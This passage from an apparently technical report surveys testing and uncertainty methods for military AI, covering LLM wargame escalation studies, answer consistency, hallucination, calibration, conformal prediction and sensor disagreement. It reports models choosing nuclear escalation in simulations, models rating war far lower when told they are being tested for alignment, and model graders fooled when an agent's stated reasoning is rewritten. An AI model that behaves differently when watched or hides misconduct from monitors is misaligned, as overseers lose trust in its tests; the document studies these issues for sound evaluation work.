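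The rules are the easiest of these to verify, because software can check exactly whether an order carries an officer's authorisation. They offer less protection when the output is advice, because an agent that ranks a poor option first has not broken any rule that a program could easily check. For a tool like Agent Network, the stated role and the variation between runs therefore matter more. Probasco and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should limit language-model tools for commanders to a defined set of tasks, and the later analysis strengthens their case. Those limits will be hard to set, though. Developers of self-driving cars can list road types, speeds and weather, but a command staff faces an opponent who is trying to create situations not on the list.

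### Wargames played by language models

Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulated crises. In an influential 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in a wargame among eight countries, with one model controlling all eight in each run. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither, and the researchers ran each version ten times. They scored every action, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

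*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated early on and that the researchers found no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated the most and was the only model its developers had not tuned with human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but that most of the models took violent or nuclear action in rare cases.

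Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version with a small open model, Mistral-7B, to see whether ordinary users could make it escalate less. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of 1.0, the average escalation score per country was 6.37, with totals from about 1 to 12. At 0.01, the average was 3.33 and the range was about 1 to 5. With the temperature kept at 1.0, telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting lowered the average to 2.76. Nuclear actions fell from about six over ten simulations to none.

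Elbaum and Panter's results show that a sentence or two in the instructions can halve a model's escalation score, so testers need to examine the exact set-up that a staff will use. The results are too weak to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten simulations without a nuclear action are compatible with a nuclear action in up to 26% of simulations, by the same calculation that testers use for error-free trials. The score also ignores whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that always gave way would have scored best.

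Time pressure can matter even more. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, which ran from surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1,000). The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

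GPT-5.2 looked restrained in games without a deadline, where the median of its highest escalation level in each game was 175 (nuclear posturing). In games with a deadline, the median was 900, above the threshold for threatening a strategic strike. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn, which the simulator's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. A tester who stopped after turn 18 would have judged the model cautious. Its opponent, Gemini, also misjudged it from its earlier behavior, citing its record of bluffing and predicting a conventional attack.

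The percentages are rough because they come from 21 games. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Still, the change is large enough that a test plan for a crisis-planning tool should include deadlines.

### Asking the same question again

In a wargame, a model's decisions can vary because the model is inconsistent or because the game unfolds differently. A simpler test is to ask a model the same question several times. Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2024 that rewording a military crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed models' decisions.

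*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) did this on a much larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and framing to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. On escalation questions, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

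All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also used a temperature of 1, and the answers would probably agree more often at a lower temperature. But a staff officer who asks a chatbot for advice is unlikely to control the temperature or the order of the options.

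Consistent answers were not a reliable sign of restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek frequently threatened nuclear force, but 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear answers. A single run can therefore badly misrepresent DeepSeek's behavior. Repeating the prompt can reveal this variation, but Gemini will often give the same answer again, even when that answer is bad.

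Details that should be irrelevant, such as the language of the prompt, can also change a model's answer. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An alliance whose staffs work in several languages would have to test its models in each one.

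### Fabricated answers

A language model can also invent facts, which engineers call hallucination. Kane and Chaudhry cite figures from HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave fabricated answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, models invented an answer up to 94% of the time. These figures may not match the error rates of the tools on GenAI.mil, because developers have since released newer models. Staff work also differs from quiz questions in that the model often has documents to consult.

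The benchmark's design is more useful than its old scores. Testers could give a model a set of intelligence reports, then ask it some questions that can be answered from the reports and others about ships and units the testers invented. The correct response to a question about an invented ship or unit is that it isn't in the reports. Testers should count fabrications and refusals separately, because a model that refused every question would never fabricate anything but would be useless.

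As with errors per image, even a low error rate per statement adds up over a whole briefing. If each briefing contains 20 factual statements, and each statement has an independent 1% chance of being invented, about 18% of briefings will contain at least one invented statement. Testers therefore need to report the rate per briefing as well as per statement. They also need to check that each cited source exists and supports the sentence that cites it. One false statement may be enough to do damage, as the AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship showed.

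### Measuring the spread and the path

Suppose testers ask two planning assistants to each assign patrol boats to the notional coast 50 times, and officers score every plan out of 100. The first assistant scores 70 every time. The second scores 75 in 45 runs and 25 in the other five, because in those five its plan leaves the main harbour unwatched. Both average 70, so they would look equal in a report that gave only the average.

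Testers who ran the second assistant five times would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing the bad plan. With 29 runs, that chance falls below 5%. A useful report would give the average, the range and the share of runs with an unacceptable result, such as a harbour left unwatched.

For these repeats, testers should keep the model version, settings, tools and starting memory the same. They can then change one thing, such as the wording or the deadline, and check whether the results vary more than they did when nothing changed. Developers often skip this comparison. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

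Testers need a variety of scenarios as well as repeated runs, because thirty runs of one crisis show how the agent handles that crisis but little about how it would handle the next one. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues used the scenario, rather than the individual response, as the unit in their statistics. Taking a majority vote among runs hides the disagreement that testers are looking for, so they still need to measure the spread.

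An agent can also reach the right final answer for a bad reason. It might correctly call a vessel a trawler after consulting a ship register that is two years out of date. It will get the next vessel wrong if that one has changed hands. To catch this, testers need a log of every source, tool and memory the agent used. They can then automate simple checks, such as whether the agent confirmed the date of a record before relying on it.

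Reading thousands of these logs takes a lot of staff time, and developers increasingly have another language model grade them. Richard and colleagues warn against relying on these grades for certification. In one experiment they cite, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the grading model's false positive rate rose by up to 90%. Model graders are better used to flag suspicious runs for a person to read.

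An agent with memory needs testing that continues after it is fielded. Richard and colleagues describe a proposal to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was at approval and regularly give it a sample of the inputs that the working agent receives. A growing gap between their answers suggests that accumulated memory is changing the working agent. Both have to answer each input several times, or testers may mistake ordinary variation for drift. If the gap is real, testers can remove memories one at a time to find the cause.

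### From simulated crises to real staff work

These results are doubtful predictors of how models behave in use, partly because models can respond to signs that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values of five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

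The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and ratings fell for every model. The chance of success had the largest effect on ratings for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models when it was included. This change came mainly from the chance of success counting for less, with only weak evidence that civilian victims counted for more.

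Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. An unusually blunt sentence changed the task, and the models answered a somewhat different question. Even without deception, a model that looks safe in an announced safety test may behave differently in an ordinary working session. Testers should therefore run each scenario with and without such cues and make some tests look like routine staff work. These tests still won't fully show how models behave in real use. Chupilkin's scenarios were obviously artificial even without the sentence, so the difference between test and real use could be larger or smaller than 13 points.

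The simulations also leave out much of what staffs do. Jensen and colleagues' original arms-control options allowed only a plain yes or no. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time proposing to cooperate under certain conditions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that a wargame's level of abstraction can influence how much moral judgement a player exercises. A model may behave differently when choosing from a list of options than when drafting an order that names a town.

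Without human players for comparison, it is also hard to tell how much of the escalation comes from the model. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), human participants and models both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, so some of the escalation in other wargames may come from the scenario. But Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

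Results from one simulation do not always carry over to another. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark by Jensen and colleagues in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, models playing the United States chose nuclear options least often, at 10%, compared with 31% for North Korea. The two benchmarks used different questions and models, and some of the gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but one could not have predicted either result from the other. The problem is an old one, and according to Probasco and colleagues, researchers have adequately validated few military models of any kind that are not based on physics.

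Simulated crises are good for comparing versions of a tool and for finding conditions, such as deadlines, that change its behaviour, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it will give bad advice in service. Testers would get better evidence by testing the complete tool, including its documents and instructions, on real staff problems from past exercises, and then running it alongside a working staff that does not act on its output.

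Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. That is enough time to repeat an automated test thousands of times, but not to run a long trial alongside a working staff. Older results are also of limited use because the models change so quickly. None of the three models in Payne's February study was among the 20 that Chupilkin reported on in September.

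## How a system detects that it is uncertain

Testing before fielding gives error rates over many cases, but a crew using the system has to decide whether to act on one answer without knowing whether it is right. The usual approach is to compute a number that tends to be higher when the model is wrong, and to pass the case to a person or another system when the number exceeds a threshold. Engineers can choose from several such numbers, which respond to different problems. Crews need them most when conditions change, but many become less reliable then.

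### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers use the term "aleatoric uncertainty" for the doubt about a fishing boat in haze, and "epistemic uncertainty" for the doubt that comes from a lack of examples of a new type of uncrewed boat.

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more training data would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that it would not. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that this account contradicts itself, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the link between lack of knowledge and reducibility. Part of the problem is that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what stays fixed. Uncertainty caused by haze is irreducible for one camera at one range, but not for a crew that can move closer or use radar.

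### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score *a* for each possible label. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*a*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ).

The largest of these numbers is the model's confidence. It looks like a probability, but only measurement can show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

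To measure this, testers sort the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. It gives 600 with 99% confidence and gets 540 of them (90%) right. It gives the other 400 with 70% confidence and gets 280 (70%) right. The calibration error, which is the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0, or 5.4 percentage points. All of it comes from a 9-point gap in the high-confidence answers, which a crew is most likely to act on. Testers should therefore report the gap at each confidence level as well as the average.

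Developers can often correct general overconfidence by dividing every raw score by a constant before applying softmax. They choose the constant using labelled data kept out of training. With two labels, dividing by about 2.1 turns a confidence of 99% into 90%. The correction does not change how answers rank by confidence, so if the unfamiliar boat had a higher confidence than the hazy one before, it still does afterwards.

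Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. On the notional coast, a stated confidence of 49% in each flag would be well calibrated. The same confidence from the same model would be far too low where hostile vessels are more common and far too high where they are rarer.

A well-calibrated model may still be useless. If 1% of the contacts on a coast were hostile, a program that gave every contact a 1% chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated but would never pick out a hostile vessel.

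### When to defer

Let *q* be the probability that the model's answer is right, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and *R* the cost of a review. Acting on the answer has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C*. A review costs *R* whatever the answer is. The system should therefore defer when

(1 − *q*)*C* > *R*, which is the same as *q* < 1 − *R*/*C*.

If an error is 50 times as bad as a review, *R*/*C* is 0.02 and the model should defer when its confidence is below 98%. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) counts a 1970 paper by Chow among the foundations of this field.

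The rule uses *q*, but the system has only the model's stated confidence. Suppose the stated confidence is 99% and the model is right 90% of the time. Since 99% is above the threshold, the system accepts the answer. If the model were right 99% of the time, the expected loss from errors would be 0.01 × 50, or half a review per accepted case. At 90%, the loss is 0.10 × 50, or five reviews per case, which is ten times as high and five times the loss from reviewing every case. Over 1,000 accepted cases, the model makes 100 errors instead of 10, and the deferral rule sends none of them to a reviewer.

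The derivation assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get a proportion *e* of deferred cases wrong, the expected loss from a review is *R* + *eC*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *R*/*C* − *e*. With reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time, the model should defer when its confidence is below 93%, because handing the case over achieves less.

It also treats all errors alike. Suppose instead that missing a hostile vessel is as bad as 500 human reviews, and treating a harmless one as hostile is as bad as 50. The system should then label a contact harmless only if the chance that it is hostile is below 0.2%, and hostile only if that chance is above 98%. It should send everything in between to a person. On a coast where 1% of contacts are hostile, an image that carries no information leaves the chance at 1%, so a person reviews the contact, which seems right.

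Choosing the values to put into the formula is harder than the algebra. There is no agreed way to weigh an officer's time against an attack on a fishing boat, and the right values for a quiet patrol will not suit a missile attack. Testers can partly avoid the problem by plotting the error rate among accepted answers against the share of cases accepted, and letting a commander choose a point on the curve. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the analysis of this trade-off to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. A stricter threshold also gives people more work.

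When inputs are unfamiliar, a system may avoid wrong answers only by withholding nearly all of its answers. *VX-One* (2026) tested a classifier for security alerts on kinds of attack that were absent from its training. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier withheld an answer 37.5% of the time and wrongly assigned 55% of cases to an attack type from its training. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the wrong assignments to 0.66%, but the classifier then withheld 97.3% of its answers. In another test with a fixed threshold, the classifier withheld almost no answers because its wrong answers had high confidence scores. No threshold helps much if wrong answers score as high as right ones. *VX-One* recommends recalibrating on data from the place of use.

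### Distance from the training data

Softmax compares the known labels only with one another, so a model trained on cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats has to divide 100% of the probability among those three, whatever is in the picture. Distance-based methods instead measure how far an input is from the training examples.

The network first turns each image into a list of several hundred or more numbers, called features. For each class *c*, engineers average the features of the training images to get a centre μ_c. A new image with features *z* then gets the score

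*s*(*z*) = min_c ‖*z* − μ_c‖,

which is its distance to the nearest class centre. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the input as unfamiliar.

Some features naturally vary more than others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by using a matrix Σ_c that records how the features of a class vary, separately and together:

*d*_c(*z*) = √[(*z* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c)].

Suppose the only features are length and mast height, which vary independently, and trawlers have standard deviations of 5 metres in length and 1 metre in mast height. A contact 5 metres longer than the average trawler is at a distance of 1, which is unremarkable. One with a mast 5 metres taller is at a distance of 5, though its plain distance from the average is the same.

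*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) uses this measure to reject unknown drones by their radio signals. For each known type, it sets the threshold at the average distance plus three standard deviations. If the distances follow a bell curve, very few known drones fall outside the threshold. This rule controls how often the system rejects a known drone, but how often it accepts an unknown one depends on how closely that drone resembles the known types.

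In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on satellite radar images of ships. The images came from FUSARShip, which shows detail down to about 1.5 metres, and OpenSARShip, which shows detail down to about 20 metres. They removed one type of ship from training and checked whether each score was higher for that type than for the known types. The results below are AUROC figures, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen unknown ship scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. Random scoring would give 50.

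| Collection and unknown type | Softmax | Dropout variance | Distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip, cargo | 62.9 | 51.7 | 59.6 |
| FUSARShip, fishing | 42.1 | 49.0 | 66.3 |
| FUSARShip, tanker | 42.5 | 50.2 | 87.9 |
| OpenSARShip, cargo | 45.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| OpenSARShip, fishing | 75.0 | 52.0 | 82.9 |
| OpenSARShip, tanker | 58.4 | 51.5 | 48.0 |

Distance was the best of these three scores in four of the six cases. It was very good at detecting unknown tankers in one collection but slightly worse than chance in the other. Softmax did worse than chance in three cases, so the models tended to be more confident about ships they had never seen than about familiar ones. These figures overstate how well the scores would work in practice, because each is the best result from six models, and a navy would have to choose its model before seeing the enemy's new ship.

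Distance was much less effective at finding ordinary mistakes among known types, often scoring near 50, probably because a blurred image of a trawler may lie close to the centre of the wrong class. A system that must handle both blurred images of known types and boats of unfamiliar types needs a calibrated confidence score as well as a distance.

### The spread of an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of versions of one model, trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Where training examples are plentiful, the versions learn much the same answers. In a gap between examples nothing forces them to agree, so their answers tend to spread out. (Models that separate teams build from different data can also disagree, but that raises the further problem of which to believe.)

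Methods that need less computation get several versions out of one network. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network on each pass. A Bayesian neural network learns a range of values for each parameter and draws a new set of values on each pass.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: H(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ. It is zero when one label has all the probability, and one bit when two labels have half each. For *T* versions with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T and average *p̄*,

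H(*p̄*) = (1/*T*) Σᵢ H(*p*ᵢ) + *I*.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average on the right estimates the aleatoric part, because it measures how unsure each version is by itself. The remainder, *I*, measures how much the versions disagree and estimates the epistemic part.

Four versions of the coastal classifier each give the hazy boat a 50% chance of being hostile. The total entropy and the average entropy of the versions are both one bit, so *I* is zero. For the uncrewed boat, two versions give a 99% chance that it is hostile and two give 1%. The averaged probability is again 50%, so the total entropy is still one bit, but each version has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so *I* is 0.92 bits. Someone who saw only the averaged probability could not tell the two boats apart.

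Real ensembles do not cleanly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of epistemic estimates, a model that fits the data badly can make the aleatoric estimate too high. A crew might then take another look at a contact when the real problem is the model. The paper also cites work in which epistemic estimates collapsed as models grew larger. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that training can destroy an ensemble's epistemic signal even when it rewards accurate probabilities. A large spread among the ensemble's versions is good evidence of trouble, but a small spread does not rule it out, because the versions may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

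The dropout results in the radar study, all close to 50, are a weak test of the general idea. Awais and colleagues applied dropout only to a small final part of the network and left the main part fixed, so the versions could hardly differ in how they processed the image.

Running ten full versions also takes about ten times as much computing as running one, which may be too much for a patrol boat's processor. Stadelmann and colleagues note that uncertainty methods often require specialist skills as well as computing power, and that many commercial systems lack such methods.

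### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any trained model. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) sets out the standard version for classifiers:

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 10%.
2. Take *n* labelled examples that played no part in training. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so that a high score means a bad answer.
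3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it τ.
4. For a new input, keep every label whose score is no higher than τ.

With 99 labelled vessels and α at 10%, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the model rates a contact as 60% trawler, 30% patrol craft and 10% tanker, the system returns the set {trawler, patrol craft}.

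The proof ranks the new vessel's score among those of the other 99. If all 100 vessels come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than τ. The proof does not depend on the model's quality, though a poor model produces larger sets. It does assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration examples and the new one would not change the probabilities. Weather that changes after calibration breaks this assumption, as does an enemy who adapts.

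A system could act when the set contains one label and defer when it contains several. However, the single-label answers may be right less than 90% of the time, because the 90% is an average over all sets. Suppose half the sets contain several labels and always include the right one, while the other half contain one label and are right 80% of the time. The overall figure is 90%, but the system acts on answers that are wrong one time in five. Testers therefore have to measure the accuracy of the single-label answers separately.

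The guarantee also doesn't apply to each class separately. On the notional coast, it would hold if the sets included the right label for 91% of harmless contacts and for none of the hostile ones. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that real sets fell short for some classes, and that the overall guarantee failed when the mix of classes changed. Developers can set a separate threshold for each class, but they need enough examples of it. A 98% guarantee for hostile vessels requires at least 49 labelled hostile vessels. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, and developers can keep the guarantee only by including "hostile" in every set.

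The 90% is also an average over many possible calibration samples. The rate a navy actually gets varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points for 99 examples and about 1 point for 999. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that between 43% and 51% of standard calibration runs fell below their target. A navy that calibrates once and needs at least 90% should use a stricter version of the method, which guarantees the rate with high confidence for the sample it has.

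The sets can be too large for a system to act on. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) applied a version of the method to satellite images from five regions, with 62 possible labels for each image. The sets included the correct label 88.6% of the time, against a target of 90%, and Asia and Europe were harder than the other regions. The typical set contained about seven labels. That narrows an analyst's search, but a system that acted only on single labels would defer most of the time.

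Combining results from repeated measurements also needs care. *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a set of candidate targets open while it collects more measurements. Its guarantee that the set contains the true target applies to each set separately. If the planner keeps only the candidates that appear in every set so far, one early miss removes the true target permanently. With a 90% guarantee for each of three sets, the guaranteed probability that the true target remains after all three is 70%.

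### When conditions change

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) measured what happens when a system is calibrated on simulated images and then used on real ones. The system estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a single image. Labelled pictures from orbit are scarce, so developers train and calibrate on synthetic ones, much as they would for a foreign aircraft that they have rarely photographed. The tests used real photographs of a mock-up in a laboratory, some under diffuse light and some under a harsh direct lamp.

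The model locates 11 points on the spacecraft, and the conformal method draws a circle around each. The answer is the set of all positions and orientations that would put every point inside its circle. The table compares how often these sets are supposed to contain the true position and orientation with how often they actually do.

| Promised | Diffuse light, calibrated on synthetic images | Diffuse light, after correction | Direct light, calibrated on synthetic images | Direct light, after correction |
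|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.4% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 92.1% | 1.5% | 87.9% |

Sometimes no position fitted all the circles, and the empty set served as a warning. In many other cases the set looked normal but did not contain the true position. These silent failures occurred in 8% of images under diffuse light and 18% under direct light at the 90% setting, and in up to 43.5% at looser settings.

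For the correction, Chenni and colleagues used a second model to make the synthetic calibration images look like the real ones. The spacecraft stayed in the same place in each image, so the labels remained valid. Silent failures fell to at most 3.3%, but the estimates became less precise. In two example images at the 90% setting, the radius of the typical circle grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

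If *P* is the distribution of scores on the altered images and *Q* the distribution on real ones, the true rate is at least

1 − α − *d*(*P*, *Q*),

where *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any event. The altered images do not have to look perfect, as long as the model makes similar errors on them. But nobody can measure *d* without labelled real images, so the corrected method no longer carries a usable guarantee. The test was also a favourable one, because the second model had learned from the same real photographs that later served as the test, though without their labels. A force preparing for an unfamiliar theatre may have few such photographs.

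Bad weather can degrade detection even more. In *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, some of them from West Point and the US Department of Defense, trained detectors on simulated drone images of a city. A model trained in clear weather had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.62 on new clear images. On the hardest mixture of rain, snow, fog, dust and leaves, precision fell to 0.16 and recall to 0.14.

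The team then added error-detection rules to discard implausible detections, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle. This simple check raised precision substantially, to 0.54, but recall fell to 0.13, so the system still missed 87% of the objects. Checking a model's detections cannot recover objects it never detected. Models trained on a single kind of bad weather did better on recall, reaching about 0.25 on the same images, although the mixture was new to them too.

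Engineers can also monitor the whole stream of inputs instead of judging images one by one. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies such monitors for drones and compares their delay and their ability to detect a change. A monitor like this could show that fog has come in and that earlier calibration no longer applies, but it is less likely to pick out a single strange boat among thousands of ordinary ones.

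Public research on military imagery is still at an early stage. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar target recognition, lists uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution detection as future work.

### When someone is trying to deceive the model

Deception is a harder test than weather because an opponent can look for inputs that get past the check. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), an older study with the US Army's research laboratory, gave fairly encouraging results. It used radar images of ten classes of army vehicle and simulated fixing a few small reflectors to each vehicle. With three reflectors, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from about 97% to between 8% and 17%. Bayesian networks, using the disagreement measure *I*, flagged 66% to 86% of the altered images while falsely flagging 10% of normal ones.

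These rates are less impressive when attacks are rare. If one vehicle in 100 carries reflectors, only 6% to 8% of the flags will be genuine. The researchers also used known examples of the attack to set the alarm threshold, and their simulated attacker tried only to change the label. An attacker who knew about the uncertainty check would look for a disguise that also kept *I* low.

Standard attacks on image classifiers can also undermine conformal prediction, according to evidence cited in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025). One defence is to calibrate on inputs altered in advance. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that with a suitable strength of alteration, the share of prediction sets containing the correct answer stayed near its target over a range of attack strengths.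 *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calculates how far that share can fall under an attack of a given size.

Size in that calculation means the total change to the numbers that make up the input. This measure suits attacks that slightly change a digital image. But fishing nets draped over an attack craft alter a large part of the picture, so the resulting limit would probably be too loose to help. For physical disguises, a navy would do better to collect examples of disguised vessels and include them in calibration, though the next disguise may be different.

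### Language models

A language model gives a probability to each word or word fragment as it writes. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer, but that number combines uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. For example, a model that is certain a ship flies the flag of Panama can word this in dozens of ways, each with a low probability.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring the spread of meanings instead. The program puts the same question to the model about ten times. Another language model then compares the answers, and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the share of answers in group *c* serves as its probability *P*(*c*), and

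semantic entropy = −Σ_c *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

If seven of ten answers mean Panama, two mean Liberia and one means Malta, the semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten mean Panama, it is zero, even if the wording varies. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. Testers also run a model repeatedly to measure its consistency, but here the system does so live, for one question, to decide whether to show the answer.

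Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. The models tested are now several generations old. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, which helps with questions about a new enemy, but its thresholds still need checking against known answers before use in the deferral rule.

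Uncertainty is harder to detect in long reports than in short answers. Farquhar and colleagues split a passage into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions afresh. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy in long answers from four fairly small models. It was 28% to 34% lower on invented claims that directly followed another invention than on the first in a run, and these follow-on inventions were nearly four times as common. An alarm on one sentence of an intelligence summary is therefore a reason to check the sentences after it, even if they raise no alarm.

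Other agents can also distort a model's confidence. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that sets of answers calibrated to contain the right one 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time when other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it detects inconsistency, so it can miss wrong answers that a model gives consistently. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, and later work suggests that the problem is common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some question sets, models were wrong on nearly half of the questions where their answers all had the same meaning. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models can invent an answer with high certainty even for questions they can answer correctly. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only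 58 for semantic entropy.

Detectors trained on the model's internal signals did much better on those questions, scoring 77 to 92. But they need labelled examples, and Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar detector got worse when new questions came from a different source than its training questions. Staff officers' questions in a new war will also come from a different source.

Neither method checks the documents the model has read. A model that relies on the outdated ship register may answer "naval" ten times out of ten, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

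## What to do when models or sensors disagree

A separately built model or another sensor can expose errors that a model makes consistently. When the two disagree, the crew needs a rule for what to do.

### What a disagreement reveals

Engineers have to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement. Two correct programs may give slightly different numbers because they round at different points, and two sensors may observe a vessel a few seconds apart. The Airbus A310 airliner used two separate programs to control its slats and flaps, according to Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a time delay. Lowering the threshold catches more real errors but causes more false alarms.

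When two sources disagree and the only labels are "hostile" and "harmless", exactly one source is wrong, but with more labels both may be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 pairs of sentences, with three labels to choose from. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. They also disagreed with one another on 22 of those, and no rule for choosing among their answers could have given the right label.

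A disagreement also changes how much a crew should trust each source. Suppose two models are each right 99% of the time. When they disagree about whether a vessel is hostile, only one is right, and because they are equally accurate overall, each is right in about half of their disagreements.

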